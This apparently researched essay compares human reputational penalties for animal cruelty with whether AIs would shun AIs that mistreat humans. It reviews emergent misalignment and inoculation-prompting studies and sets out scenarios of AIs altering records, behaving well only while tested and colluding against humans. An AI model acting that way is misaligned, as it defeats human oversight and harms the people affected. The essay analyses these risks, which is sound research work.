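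In her 2024 memoir, Kristi Noem, then governor of South Dakota, described shooting her 14-month-old hunting dog, Cricket, after it attacked a neighbour's chickens and tried to bite her. She then shot a bad-tempered goat. She meant the story to show that she could make hard decisions, but it quickly ended talk of her as Donald Trump's running mate, according to The Irish Times' *Kristi Noem falls from grace after disastrous handling of Trump’s immigration policy* (2026). About seven months later, Trump chose her to run the Department of Homeland Security.

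Trump fired Noem in March 2026. Two days earlier, the Republican senator Thom Tillis had brought up her dog Cricket at a hearing. He argued that she had acted hastily and on little information with the dog, and again in Minneapolis, where immigration agents had shot two protesters dead. Tillis was connecting her treatment of an animal to her treatment of people, though he was talking about bad judgement as much as cruelty. He had also voted to confirm her in 2025, when the story was already well known. Walsh (2026), in *Celebrate Kristi Noem’s Firing. But Keep Protesting ICE*, thinks the dog probably didn't influence Trump. Zeteo's *Trump Axes His Puppy Killer* attributes the firing mainly to her testimony that Trump had approved a $220 million advertising campaign. Trump gave her a new post as a special envoy, and by October she had changed job titles for the third time that year, according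 to Verbalaitis (2026), in *ICE Barbie’s Career Takes Weird New Twist*.

### What famous cases cannot show

We know about these four people because they angered millions. Cases of animal cruelty that nobody cares about don't become famous, so these four probably faced worse consequences than most people who hurt animals.

They could also understate the consequences for an ordinary person whose cruelty becomes known. Employers had a strong reason to take Vick and Zouma back because few people can play football as well. Yoan Zouma's team, in the fifth tier of English football, suspended him for his part in the video. A warehouse worker filmed kicking a cat might lose his job and never learn whether the next employer had searched for his name.

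Better evidence would come from following ordinary people. Researchers could, for example, check whether the 153 people in the files of the Massachusetts animal protection society lost more jobs, friends and partners than their matched neighbours. They would also need to separate the effect of the cruelty becoming known from the effect of the other crimes and drinking that often accompany cruelty.

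### Penalties from courts and from everyone else

Reputation is only part of what these people suffered. The table separates what courts imposed from what other people did on their own.

| Person | Courts | Other people | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vick | 23-month prison sentence | Lost Nike contract, NFL suspension | Two seasons; Nike returned after four years |
| Palmer | Nothing | Protests, threats, closure of his practice | About six weeks away from work |
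| Zouma | 180 hours of community service, five-year ban on keeping cats | Club fine, lost Adidas contract and place in the French team | Kept playing for his club; never played for France again |
| Noem | Nothing | Lost her chance of the vice-presidential nomination | About seven months until Trump chose her for his cabinet |

The courts played no part in Palmer's and Noem's losses. National Geographic (2017) notes that Palmer never faced legal action, despite public pressure to charge him in Zimbabwe. West Ham and Adidas acted against Zouma in February, before the court did in June, so they weren't waiting for a conviction. West Ham's fine was also far larger than the £9,000 in court costs he had to pay. Even the prosecution came from observers in a sense, since a charity, the RSPCA, brought it privately.

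In Vick's case, the effect of the cruelty itself is harder to isolate. The NFL suspended him after his guilty plea, and its commissioner objected to his involvement in gambling as well as to the cruelty. Prison would have kept him from playing even without the suspension.

Of the four, only Vick, who went to prison, lost whole years of his career. This might mean that a bad reputation alone rarely does lasting damage. But Vick had also done the worst things, over several years. A man who did the same and avoided prison might have found it even harder to return, because people might have felt that he hadn't been punished enough.

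### Whether individuals hold back

Zouma and Noem don't seem to have foreseen the damage to their reputations. Zouma let his brother film him, and Noem described the shooting in her own book. She seems to have expected credit for it, perhaps because many farmers regard shooting a dog that kills poultry as an unpleasant duty. Concern for reputation can't restrain someone who misjudges how others will react. But it may have restrained other people, whose cases didn't make the news because they foresaw the damage and didn't hurt the animal.

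Palmer reportedly went hunting again four years after Cecil's death. According to The Independent's *Dentist who slaughtered Cecil the lion ‘hunts and kills protected wild ram’*, he was one of two men photographed in Mongolia with a dead argali, a large wild sheep. Someone had cropped the picture so that the men's faces didn't show. If the report is right, the outcry over Cecil did not stop Palmer from hunting, but it may have made him or his companion more careful about being recognised.

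Other hunters were not deterred for long either. Fewer came to Zimbabwe in the months after Cecil's death, but a trophy hunter killed Cecil's son Xanda in 2017. PETA Asia's *Hunter Kills Beloved Lion Outside the Same Park Where Cecil Was Killed* (2021) reports that an American killed another well-known lion, Mopane, near the same park.

Airlines changed their conduct more readily than hunters did. More than 42 restricted the transport of hunting trophies in 2015 and 2016, according to the Humane Society of the United States' *Protecting Cecil's legacy*, although some were only reaffirming existing bans. Legislators did less, and Popular Science's *Cecil the Lion's infamous death didn't actually do much to change trophy-hunting* notes that the new protection the United States gave lions in December 2015 was a response to a petition from 2011. An airline loses very little business by refusing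 lions' heads, while a hunter who stops hunting gives up something he will pay tens of thousands of dollars to do.

### Undercover footage and pledges by companies

Companies are a better test than individuals because they employ people to think about their reputations and publish figures. Much of what the public knows about farms and slaughterhouses comes from campaigners who take jobs there and carry hidden cameras.

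In 2011 the campaign group Mercy for Animals released footage of hens at Sparboe Farms, a large American egg producer. McDonald's and Target stopped buying Sparboe's eggs almost at once. Both companies could keep selling eggs by buying from other producers, whose hens possibly lived in similar cages.

Footage of cruelty can also have legal consequences. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released video of workers at Hallmark/Westland, a Californian slaughterhouse, using forklifts and electric prods on cows too weak to stand. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history, and never recovered. But it recalled the beef because cows that cannot stand may carry disease and food safety rules restricted their slaughter, so we can't tell how many customers would have left over the cruelty alone.

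Consumers as a whole seem to react weakly to news about how farm animals are treated. The economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk estimated that growing media coverage of farm animals' welfare reduced American demand for pork and poultry by a few per cent between 1999 and 2008. Campaigners have therefore concentrated on companies with famous brands. They typically ask a restaurant chain to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and threaten to publicise its use of eggs from caged hens if it refuses.

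Hundreds of companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. In 2015 McDonald's gave itself ten years to do this in the United States and Canada, and in early 2024 it said it had already reached the target in the United States. Around the same time, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups that campaign for these pledges, reported that companies had kept nearly nine in ten of the pledges that had come due. The Alliance has an interest in showing that its campaigns succeed, and it relies largely on what companies report. But the share of American laying hens living without cages also rose, from roughly a tenth in 2015 to about 40 per cent in 2024.

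Reputation doesn't fully explain the move to cage-free eggs. California voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, and several other states passed similar laws, so some producers had to change regardless of what their customers thought of them. Some companies also broke their promises. The supermarket chain Kroger promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but later lowered its target to about 70 per cent by 2030.

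Companies seem more likely to keep a promise about animal welfare when it costs them little. Cage-free eggs cost perhaps a third more to produce, but eggs are a small part of what a restaurant spends. Switching to slower-growing chickens is a much larger expense for a company that sells mostly chicken. KFC's British business promised in 2019 to make that switch and later withdrew, which suggests that it worried more about the expense than about criticism.

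### SeaWorld after *Blackfish*

SeaWorld, an American marine park company, is the best-known example of a business that suffered over its treatment of animals. The 2013 documentary *Blackfish* told the story of Tilikum, a captive orca that had killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at the company's Florida park in 2010. It argued that captivity had made him dangerous.

Attendance at SeaWorld's parks fell 8 per cent, from about 24.4 million in 2012 to 22.4 million in 2014. Southwest Airlines ended its partnership with SeaWorld after more than 25 years. In August 2014 SeaWorld's shares lost about a third of their value in one day, after the company reported poor results and acknowledged that publicity about a proposed Californian ban on orca shows had hurt attendance.

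It is hard to say how much of this the film caused. SeaWorld had also raised its prices, and Universal had just opened a new Harry Potter attraction near the Florida park. But the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused SeaWorld and its former chief executive of misleading investors by denying that the film had hurt business. In 2018 they paid more than $5 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

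In March 2016 SeaWorld announced that it would stop breeding orcas, so the ones it had would be its last. The loss of reputation, or the fear of losing more, probably changed how the company treated its animals. But regulators were also pressing for this change. California's coastal commission had already tried to let SeaWorld build larger tanks only if it stopped breeding orcas. SeaWorld also kept its existing orcas and its dolphins, and by 2022 it was earning more revenue than ever.

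SeaWorld's visitors stayed away because they didn't want to pay for keeping orcas in tanks, or no longer enjoyed the show. They had no reason to fear that the company would cheat them over a ticket. The observers in the argument about AI also avoid an agent that mistreats others, but they do so because they fear that it will exploit them too. Customers' boycotts are therefore weak evidence about whether people avoid an agent out of that fear.

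### Laws against filming on farms

A company that expects bad publicity can treat its animals better or make it harder for people to see them. Some American farming groups tried to do the latter by lobbying for laws against undercover investigations. Critics call these ag-gag laws. Kansas passed an early one in 1990, and several states followed after 2010, when hidden cameras had become small and cheap.

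After Mercy for Animals released footage of workers beating cows at one of Idaho's largest dairies, the state passed a law in 2014 that made it a crime to film a farm's operations without the owner's consent or to get in by lying. Someone who filmed a beating could go to jail for a year, twice the maximum for a first offence of cruelty to animals.

Courts have struck down much of this legislation because the American constitution protects free speech, including some lies. A federal judge overturned Utah's law in 2017. In 2018 an appeals court rejected Idaho's ban on filming but let the state punish people who lie to get a job on a farm with the intent to harm the farm. Other appeals courts struck down the main parts of Kansas's law in 2021 and, in 2023, barred North Carolina from applying its law to people gathering news.

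Iowa has been more successful. A court threw out part of its first law, but legislators passed narrower ones, and in 2024 an appeals court upheld two of them. One punishes people who lie to get into a farm they intend to harm, and the other increases the penalty for trespassers who use a camera. So investigators can still work in much of the country, but in some states they risk prosecution.

Hiding can itself damage a reputation if people notice it. In 2016 the animal welfare researcher Jesse Robbins and colleagues reported an experiment in which Americans who were told about ag-gag laws trusted farmers less than other participants did and were more in favour of laws to protect farm animals. They may have reasoned that farmers with nothing to hide would not mind cameras. But the loss of trust affects farmers in general, including those who opposed the laws, while the farms with the most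 to hide benefit most. It also depends on people hearing about the laws, and most shoppers probably haven't.

### When the loss of reputation changes conduct

Companies changed their conduct mainly when the chance of discovery (*p*) or the resulting loss (*L*) was large, or the gain from mistreatment (*G*) was small.

Visibility raises *p*. A video hurt Zouma more than a rumour could have, and the laws against filming would be pointless if footage had no effect.

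Observers must also know whom to blame. Campaigners put pressure on McDonald's because everybody knows its name, whereas few shoppers could name an egg producer. Observers are also more likely to react if they know the victim. Sport hunters killed 24 of the 62 lions that the Oxford researchers had tagged, and most of those deaths caused no stir abroad. Cecil's death did, partly because he had a name and tourists had photographed him.

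A cheap alternative lowers *G*. Restaurants could buy different eggs, and airlines could fill the hold with other cargo. Reputation has done less to stop practices that are expensive to give up, including most of those that harm the largest numbers of animals.

Finally, the people who disapprove need something to withhold. Adidas could easily find another footballer to wear its boots. West Ham had paid nearly £30 million for Zouma six months earlier and would have suffered by leaving him out, so it fined him and kept picking him. In 2012, after news broke that King Juan Carlos of Spain had been hunting elephants in Botswana, the Spanish branch of the conservation charity WWF voted to remove him as its honorary president. He apologised but stayed on the throne for two more years, and by the time he abdicated he faced larger scandals.

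Noem needed broad public approval to help Trump win an election, and she lost that chance. A cabinet secretary mainly needs the president's approval, and The Irish Times describes Trump as at best indifferent to dogs. Most people horrified by what she did to Cricket therefore had no way to punish her. Other AIs might also be unable to punish an AI that mistreated humans, if it needed nothing from them or they could not do without it.

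## Whether harmful conduct spreads in AI systems, and how they judge others

People avoid a man who beats dogs partly because they expect him to behave badly in other ways too. An AI would have the same reason to avoid another AI that mistreated humans only if AI systems that behave badly in one way also tend to behave badly in others. It would also have to make that inference and act on it. Researchers have tested parts of this on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of human text.

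### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally gives helpful and harmless answers, on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention.

They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice. This is emergent misalignment, in which an AI model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct behaves harmfully in many other ways.

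The model gave bad answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance, according to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the misconduct spread. The rate also varies from question to question, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

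Two comparisons help explain the result. Models trained on similar exchanges with secure code did not give bad answers to unrelated questions, so further training on code wasn't enough to cause them. In the other comparison, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security course, and the bad answers largely disappeared.

Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice did not become misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment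 with Persona Features* (2026), several models trained on bad examples gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and subject, while models trained on good examples rarely did.

These experiments have an advantage over research on the Link, where it is hard to separate the effects of cruelty from those of a violent upbringing or a callous temperament. The researchers start with identical copies of a model and change only the examples, so the examples must cause the difference.

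### Persona features

Wang and colleagues also studied what had changed inside the models. While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. They used a technique that breaks this state into about 2.1 million features, each tending to be active on a particular kind of text. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the answers changed.

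The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained copies improved their answers. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

They suggest that a model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. A villain is more likely than a decent mechanic to give someone dangerous advice about brakes. Training a model to give such advice therefore makes it more likely to imitate a villain on other subjects too, for example by recommending bank robbery.

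Nadaf found support for this in a smaller model. Before any bad training, some of the model's internal activity depended on whether the speaker was supposed to be reckless or careful, and this pattern was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the pattern during bad training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad conduct, so the experiment doesn't show that one can prevent only the spread.

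Even training on harmless conduct can cause some emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found this when they trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not when they trained on popular tastes. Perhaps human writers often give odd tastes to unpleasant characters. AI observers that relied on the same association might distrust a harmless eccentric.

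### Bad conduct with permission

The security course suggests that bad conduct spreads less when the circumstances explain it. Researchers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. They leave the bad examples unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the bad conduct or describes the assistant as one that would do it. After training, they remove the instruction.

Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant," which greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual tastes, although the models still learned the narrow conduct. A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad conduct had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think the right instruction makes the examples less surprising, so there is less need for training to change the model in general. In a separate study also called *Inoculation Prompting*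 (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), asking for the bad conduct during training made models less likely to learn the conduct itself.

Some developers have told a model during training that it may cheat on programming tasks, which comes closer to giving it permission than calling it evil does. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation reduced the emergent misalignment from such cheating by 75 to 90 per cent in the training of a commercial system.

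The technique doesn't always work so well. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code for teaching, the model trained on the teaching version gave at least as many bad answers (4.5 to 8 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2). Dubiński, Betley and colleagues also found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculated models could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembled the training material. Models trained on the security-course version did this too, although nobody had noticed it in the original experiment.

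### Kant and accepted harm

These results resemble Kant's claim that cruelty to animals hardens people towards other people. In both cases, practice at one kind of bad conduct makes other kinds more likely. None of these researchers make the comparison.

Harmful conduct may spread differently in AI models than in people. Kant thought that cruelty gradually weakens a person's sympathy. If Wang and colleagues are right, training on bad examples changes a model because the examples are evidence of a certain type of character, which the model then imitates. For people, the claim that cruelty changes character is separate from the claim that it reveals character, but bad examples seem to change these models' character because of what the examples would reveal about a human who wrote them.

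This would also explain why permission matters, though the better comparison here is with harm to animals that people accept. Insecure code written for a security course has an innocent explanation, just as a slaughterman's job explains why he kills pigs. An AI trained to exploit humans under rules that treated this as normal might therefore still deal honestly with other AIs. Those AIs would then have little reason to avoid it, however badly the humans fared.

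The comparison is imperfect because Kant was writing about how people's own actions change them, whereas Betley and colleagues chose the examples that changed the model. Also, a chatbot that insults a customer isn't normally changed by doing so. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to Kant's idea, because the developer rewards some of the model's own answers and the model becomes more likely to give similar ones. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment this way too, by rewarding wrong answers, and one of the models referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

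The other reason is that the models probably learned these associations from people. In stories, characters who are cruel to animals are seldom reliable in their dealings with people. A model trained on many stories may link bad qualities because authors do. We can't assume that an AI trained mainly in another way, such as by trading with copies of itself, would link them.

### From kindness to animals to kindness to humans

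Good conduct can also spread. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, began with a small model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They gave it examples of good responses to one narrow kind of request, such as requests for help with harassment. The model became safer on many subjects, including some they had removed from the examples.

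*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Kant's concern. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who work for a group that promotes compassion in AI, trained one copy of a model on artificial documents that presented concern for animals' welfare as sensible and effective but never mentioned humans. For comparison, they trained another copy on documents about urban density. The first copy gave significantly more compassionate answers on a 15-question test that included compassion towards humans, and the difference remained after further training on unrelated material.

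This is roughly what humane education is meant to achieve with children, but it is a small result. The study used one small model and made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. Its documents also repeatedly used phrases such as "sentient beings", which covers humans, so the model may not have had to generalize much from animals to humans.

None of these experiments tested the reverse by training a model on cruelty to animals and then measuring how it treated humans. That would be easy to do, and researchers could also train a version on ordinary farming practices. If training on cat torture made a model treat humans worse and training on piglet castration didn't, that would be good evidence that models distinguish cruelty from accepted harm in much the way people do.

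### How language models judge harm to animals

Most models seem to have learned what people accept. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as things for people to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. The share classified as morally wrong was 49 per cent for statements about fur, 38 per cent for hunting, 30 per cent for leather and 28 per cent for meat.

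This was not because the models had especially harsh opinions about animals. On a questionnaire where 7 is the most speciesist score, seven models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans averaged about 3.6. But when the same models had to choose which sinking boat to save, a dilemma Wilks and colleagues had given to children and adults, they nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Most adults had also saved the human, but by a much smaller majority.

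Mental ability seemed to matter as well as species. In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. Unlike people, the models had no preference when the two had equal mental abilities, and when the chimpanzee's were greater, five of the seven chose the chimpanzee. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the question drew attention to mental ability, which may have affected the answers. If the preference is real, it isn't very reassuring for humans, because AIs that valued others by their abilities might care less about humans than about each other.

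In their last test, they asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models objected 95 per cent of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but accepted it 59 per cent of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) had earlier found that OpenAI's models didn't reject common uses of animals unless the researchers added an instruction against speciesism.

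These are mostly judgements of acts, so we can't tell from them whether a model would think worse of the man in the pigskin jacket or trust him less with money.

### Preferring text written by AI

AI observers might also favour other AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had language models choose between two texts about the same thing, one written by a human and one by a model. The models mostly chose the model-written text for product descriptions and scientific papers. Laurito and colleagues worry that AI agents that make economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

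*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, found no sign that models favoured their own output over that of other models, which suggests that they like a certain style rather than feel loyalty to the writer. This preference could still affect reputation. If a human complained about an AI and the AI sent a well-written denial, an AI observer might find the denial more convincing. Nobody seems to have tested this.

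### Reputation among models

Language models can use information about reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models thousands of cases in which one person helped another or refused, and asked whether the potential helper deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse.

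The models disagreed about how to judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation. Some thought badly of anyone who refused to help, whoever needed it. Others excused refusing to help a person with a bad reputation, and a few thought badly of people who did help such a person. Pires and colleagues simulated a population that followed each rule. When everyone agreed on everyone else's reputation, cooperation ranged from about 0.24 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the rule. The rule that did best under those conditions did very badly when people formed their own opinions.

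The recipients in these cases were people with reputations of their own. Animals have none in this sense, so people can't usually excuse cruelty to a dog by saying that it had treated others badly. AIs could say this about humans, and if AIs came to regard humans as bad partners, several of these rules would let an AI refuse to help humans without damaging its reputation.

Models also treat partners differently according to reputation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The models cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4 per cent with those described as competitive. (The paper also gives 33.4 for another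 condition, so one of the two may be a misprint.) The partner's actual play affected cooperation more than reputation did. Newer models that reason before answering also relied mainly on reputation and the partner's play, and some regularly betrayed their partners in the last round.

*Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,017 people in a game where an onlooker can pay to punish unfairness, and concluded that the models gave more weight to emotion than to cost. Models might therefore be willing to punish an AI that exploited humans, if they considered the exploitation unfair. But according to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), current models tend to judge reputations too forgivingly to prevent exploitation in the long run.

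The prospect of a bad reputation has had mixed effects on models' conduct. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined markets in which customers rely on an expert to tell them what they need, as drivers rely on a mechanic. Among experts instructed to care about efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and made them less likely to do too little for customers with serious problems, but more likely to sell unnecessary work. Among self-interested experts, it made almost no difference to how often they did too little. This is discouraging, because self-interested agents are the ones most in need of restraint.

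Other researchers have studied whether cooperation can develop among models that never meet the same partner twice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), models play a donation game over many generations, and in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents can gossip publicly about each other. As in the human versions of these games, the recipients are other players.

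No published study appears to have tested whether AIs rate or choose partners by how those partners have treated humans or animals. This is the most important gap in the evidence, and it wouldn't be hard to fill. Researchers could offer a model two trading partners with equally good records of dealing with AIs, one of which had repeatedly deceived elderly customers. They could then see which partner the model chose and how much profit it would give up to avoid the deceptive one. In a second version, they could tell the model that the deception was legal and that most AIs in that market did the same.

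### Whether these judgements would last

Even if today's models passed such a test, later training could change the result. The document-trained model in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's research scored 77 per cent on a test of compassion towards animals, but only 48 per cent after training on 2,500 unrelated examples. Its lead over a model that had learned about animals from questions and answers fell from 36 percentage points to 6, and after 5,000 examples the lead had almost disappeared.

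Judgements also change between versions of a model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet condemned 30, 19 and 21 per cent of Jotautaitė and colleagues' statements about animals. Pires and colleagues found large differences between models from the same company. They also changed several models' rules for judging others by adding an instruction, such as to consider what would encourage cooperation.

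On the other hand, later training doesn't always remove what a model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well on their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues gave models as many as 10,000 good examples after training them on insecure code, and bad conduct still returned when the questions resembled the earlier training. Good judgements might also persist only in some contexts. An AI might then condemn the mistreatment of humans when asked for its moral opinion but ignore it when choosing a supplier.

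Whether AIs distrust other AIs that mistreat humans would depend largely on what developers reward. If developers train AIs to make profitable deals with other AIs, they will favour any judgement that helps predict which partners will cheat. The distrust would survive if AIs that mistreat humans also cheated their partners more often. If most mistreatment of humans were permitted, and the AIs that took part in it were otherwise as honest as the rest, distrusting them would only lose business, and training would tend to remove the distrust.

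## Where the analogy with humans under advanced AI fails

Even if training left AIs with no dislike of harming humans, they might have selfish reasons to avoid it. Several writers have proposed such reasons. Most say little about reputation, but their arguments depend on some of the same steps as the reputation argument.

### Laws, messages and a golden rule

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would want low prices, people they liked and little risk of robbery, and would hardly care how the locals answered surveys about values. Hanson expects humans to be in a similar position once robots are far more capable. Humans would have few skills to sell, but they could live comfortably on what they owned if the robots dealt with them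 under the same law that kept the peace among robots. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently.

Katja Grace at first thought it unlikely that law would protect humans from uncaring AI, but she partly changed her mind. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law could protect the weak. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law exists when a very large group commits in advance to siding with the victim. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to win over most of the group, and any member he approaches may report him. Even if he succeeds, the precedent makes it easier for the majority to rob another minority, and many members of the majority would have to wonder whether they were next.

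Law of this kind requires only that its enforcers fear a world in which robbery succeeds. Nobody has to infer anything about the robber's character, so such law could protect humans even if AIs learned nothing about each other from how they treated humans.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) gives AIs about 40 reasons to spare humans, whatever the AIs' goals are. One reason, very close to the argument about reputation, is that later AIs, or even aliens, might judge an AI's trustworthiness by how it treated the humans who made it. Turchin also mentions J. Storrs Hall's *Beyond AI* (2007), which has an open letter urging AIs to keep the consciences people gave them, because a conscience will help them cooperate with other AIs. Turchin estimates that his own message has about a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous AI safer.

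The statistician I. J. Good apparently proposed a more general principle, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it. He thought the idea wonderful but admitted it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

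An AI could benefit from a reputation for treating humans well, because a stronger AI that sees how it treats them may treat it accordingly. But the stronger AI needs a reason to do so, such as the chance of meeting something stronger still, and an AI that knew it was the strongest would have none. This argument for treating humans well is therefore most persuasive when no AI can be sure it is the strongest.

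In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals, and whether they could then justifiably use us for their own benefit. He described a hierarchy with three levels. Nobody may sacrifice a being at the top for anyone else's sake. A being in the middle may be sacrificed for those above it but not for its equals, and a being at the bottom may be sacrificed for its equals too. Humans tend to put themselves at the top, but they might be in the middle if more advanced beings existed. They would then have firm rights against each other but very weak ones against a more advanced AI.

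Humans could reply with Nozick's own theory of rights. *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn, 2017) explains that Nozick thought people had rights because they can guide their lives by an overall conception of how they want to live. Humans would keep this ability however clever AIs became. An AI that accepted this ability as the threshold for full rights would have to respect human rights, but an AI might prefer a threshold that only AIs could reach.

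### Hidden conduct and inspection

Conduct affects reputation only if observers first learn what happened. A man who beats a dog can't make his neighbours forget what they heard, but an AI might be able to alter the records of what it did or harm people without their noticing.

Unlike animals, humans can testify about how they are treated, but only if they understand what was done to them. Conitzer compares humans under AI to ants under humans, and imagines people who get great satisfaction from protecting ants. They breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside ant colonies and then kill them with spears. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it dies. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, and the people couldn't explain it to them. Conitzer thinks humans might be equally unable to grasp what a superintelligent AI had done to them.

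Other AIs might notice what humans missed, and they could inspect an AI more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a person. A developer could run copies of it through thousands of situations in which it could exploit people, then publish the results. However, an AI that recognised the tests might behave well only until they ended, like people who are kind only when others are watching. Its owner might also refuse inspections, just as some farmers lobbied for laws against hidden cameras.

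Turchin hopes to make AIs suspect that they might always be observed. He builds on an idea from Rolf Nelson, who promised in 2007 that if people ever created a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the dangerous AIs that might have existed instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real dangerous AI would then have to consider whether it was simulated.

An AI that took this seriously would never assume it had no chance of being discovered, but it might think the promise too improbable to matter. Turchin also warns that an AI that believed it was in a simulation might start serving the imagined simulators instead of the people who built it, and nobody knows what it would think the simulators wanted.

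### Observers who profit

Other AIs might see humans losing their homes and not think it wrong, particularly if those AIs benefited. If one AI cleared farmland to build data centres and sold the computing power cheaply, its customers would benefit from harm to humans, much as people who buy meat benefit from harm to animals.

Milburn reports that in a 1983 book review Nozick suggested that members of any species may legitimately give each other extra weight, although he recognised that his arguments for this were weak. AIs are not a species, but they could make the same claim to justify favouring each other, and humans who had used it to defend eating pigs would find it awkward to object.

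A defender of Hanson can reply that AIs needn't disapprove of robbing humans, as long as they uphold the law against it. The law is probably why people leave the property of some unpopular groups alone. Grace suggests looking at criminals, hated minorities and others whom most people wouldn't mind robbing. She thinks the law usually protects them from much worse treatment, though she says she hasn't studied this closely.

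Law has sometimes failed terribly to protect people. In the 1930s, the German state used legislation to strip Jews of their property. Grace would call this a breakdown of law, since by "law" she means only rules that stop people from dominating one another. But humans under advanced AI would still want to know how likely such a breakdown was.

Grace thinks AIs are most likely to rob a group when an obvious line separates it from everyone else. AIs that robbed a random minority would have to worry about the precedent, but AIs that robbed humans could treat this as a special case. The line would also make it easier for AIs to act together, because each could guess which side the others would take without anyone proposing a conspiracy. She therefore thinks it would be a terrible idea to give humans and AIs separate legal systems. She also thinks humans would be safer if there were many kinds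 of robots and robot-human mixtures, and plenty of trade and friendship between humans and AIs.

AIs might also have less use for law than people do. The notice for the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) explains that rules help people cope with limited memories, bias and the difficulty of coordinating large groups. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. Hanson could answer that even very clever AIs would want different things and need some way to settle disputes. This seems right, but humans might not be able to use their method. For instance, if AIs settled disputes by exchanging millions of detailed predictions, a human with a complaint would have to trust an AI to make it for him.

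### What an AI could infer

A woman who hears that a man has tortured a cat has reason to fear him, because he could hurt her too and the sympathy that should have stopped him is part of what protects her. An AI that learns another AI mistreats humans may have no similar reason to fear it. Other AIs may keep their agreements with the first AI for reasons unrelated to sympathy, and it may know that they distinguish sharply between humans and AIs.

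Nozick's point about butchers also applies to AIs. An AI might be much better than a butcher at keeping its treatment of one group from affecting its treatment of another. If other AIs knew this, they could learn little about how it would treat them from how it treated humans.

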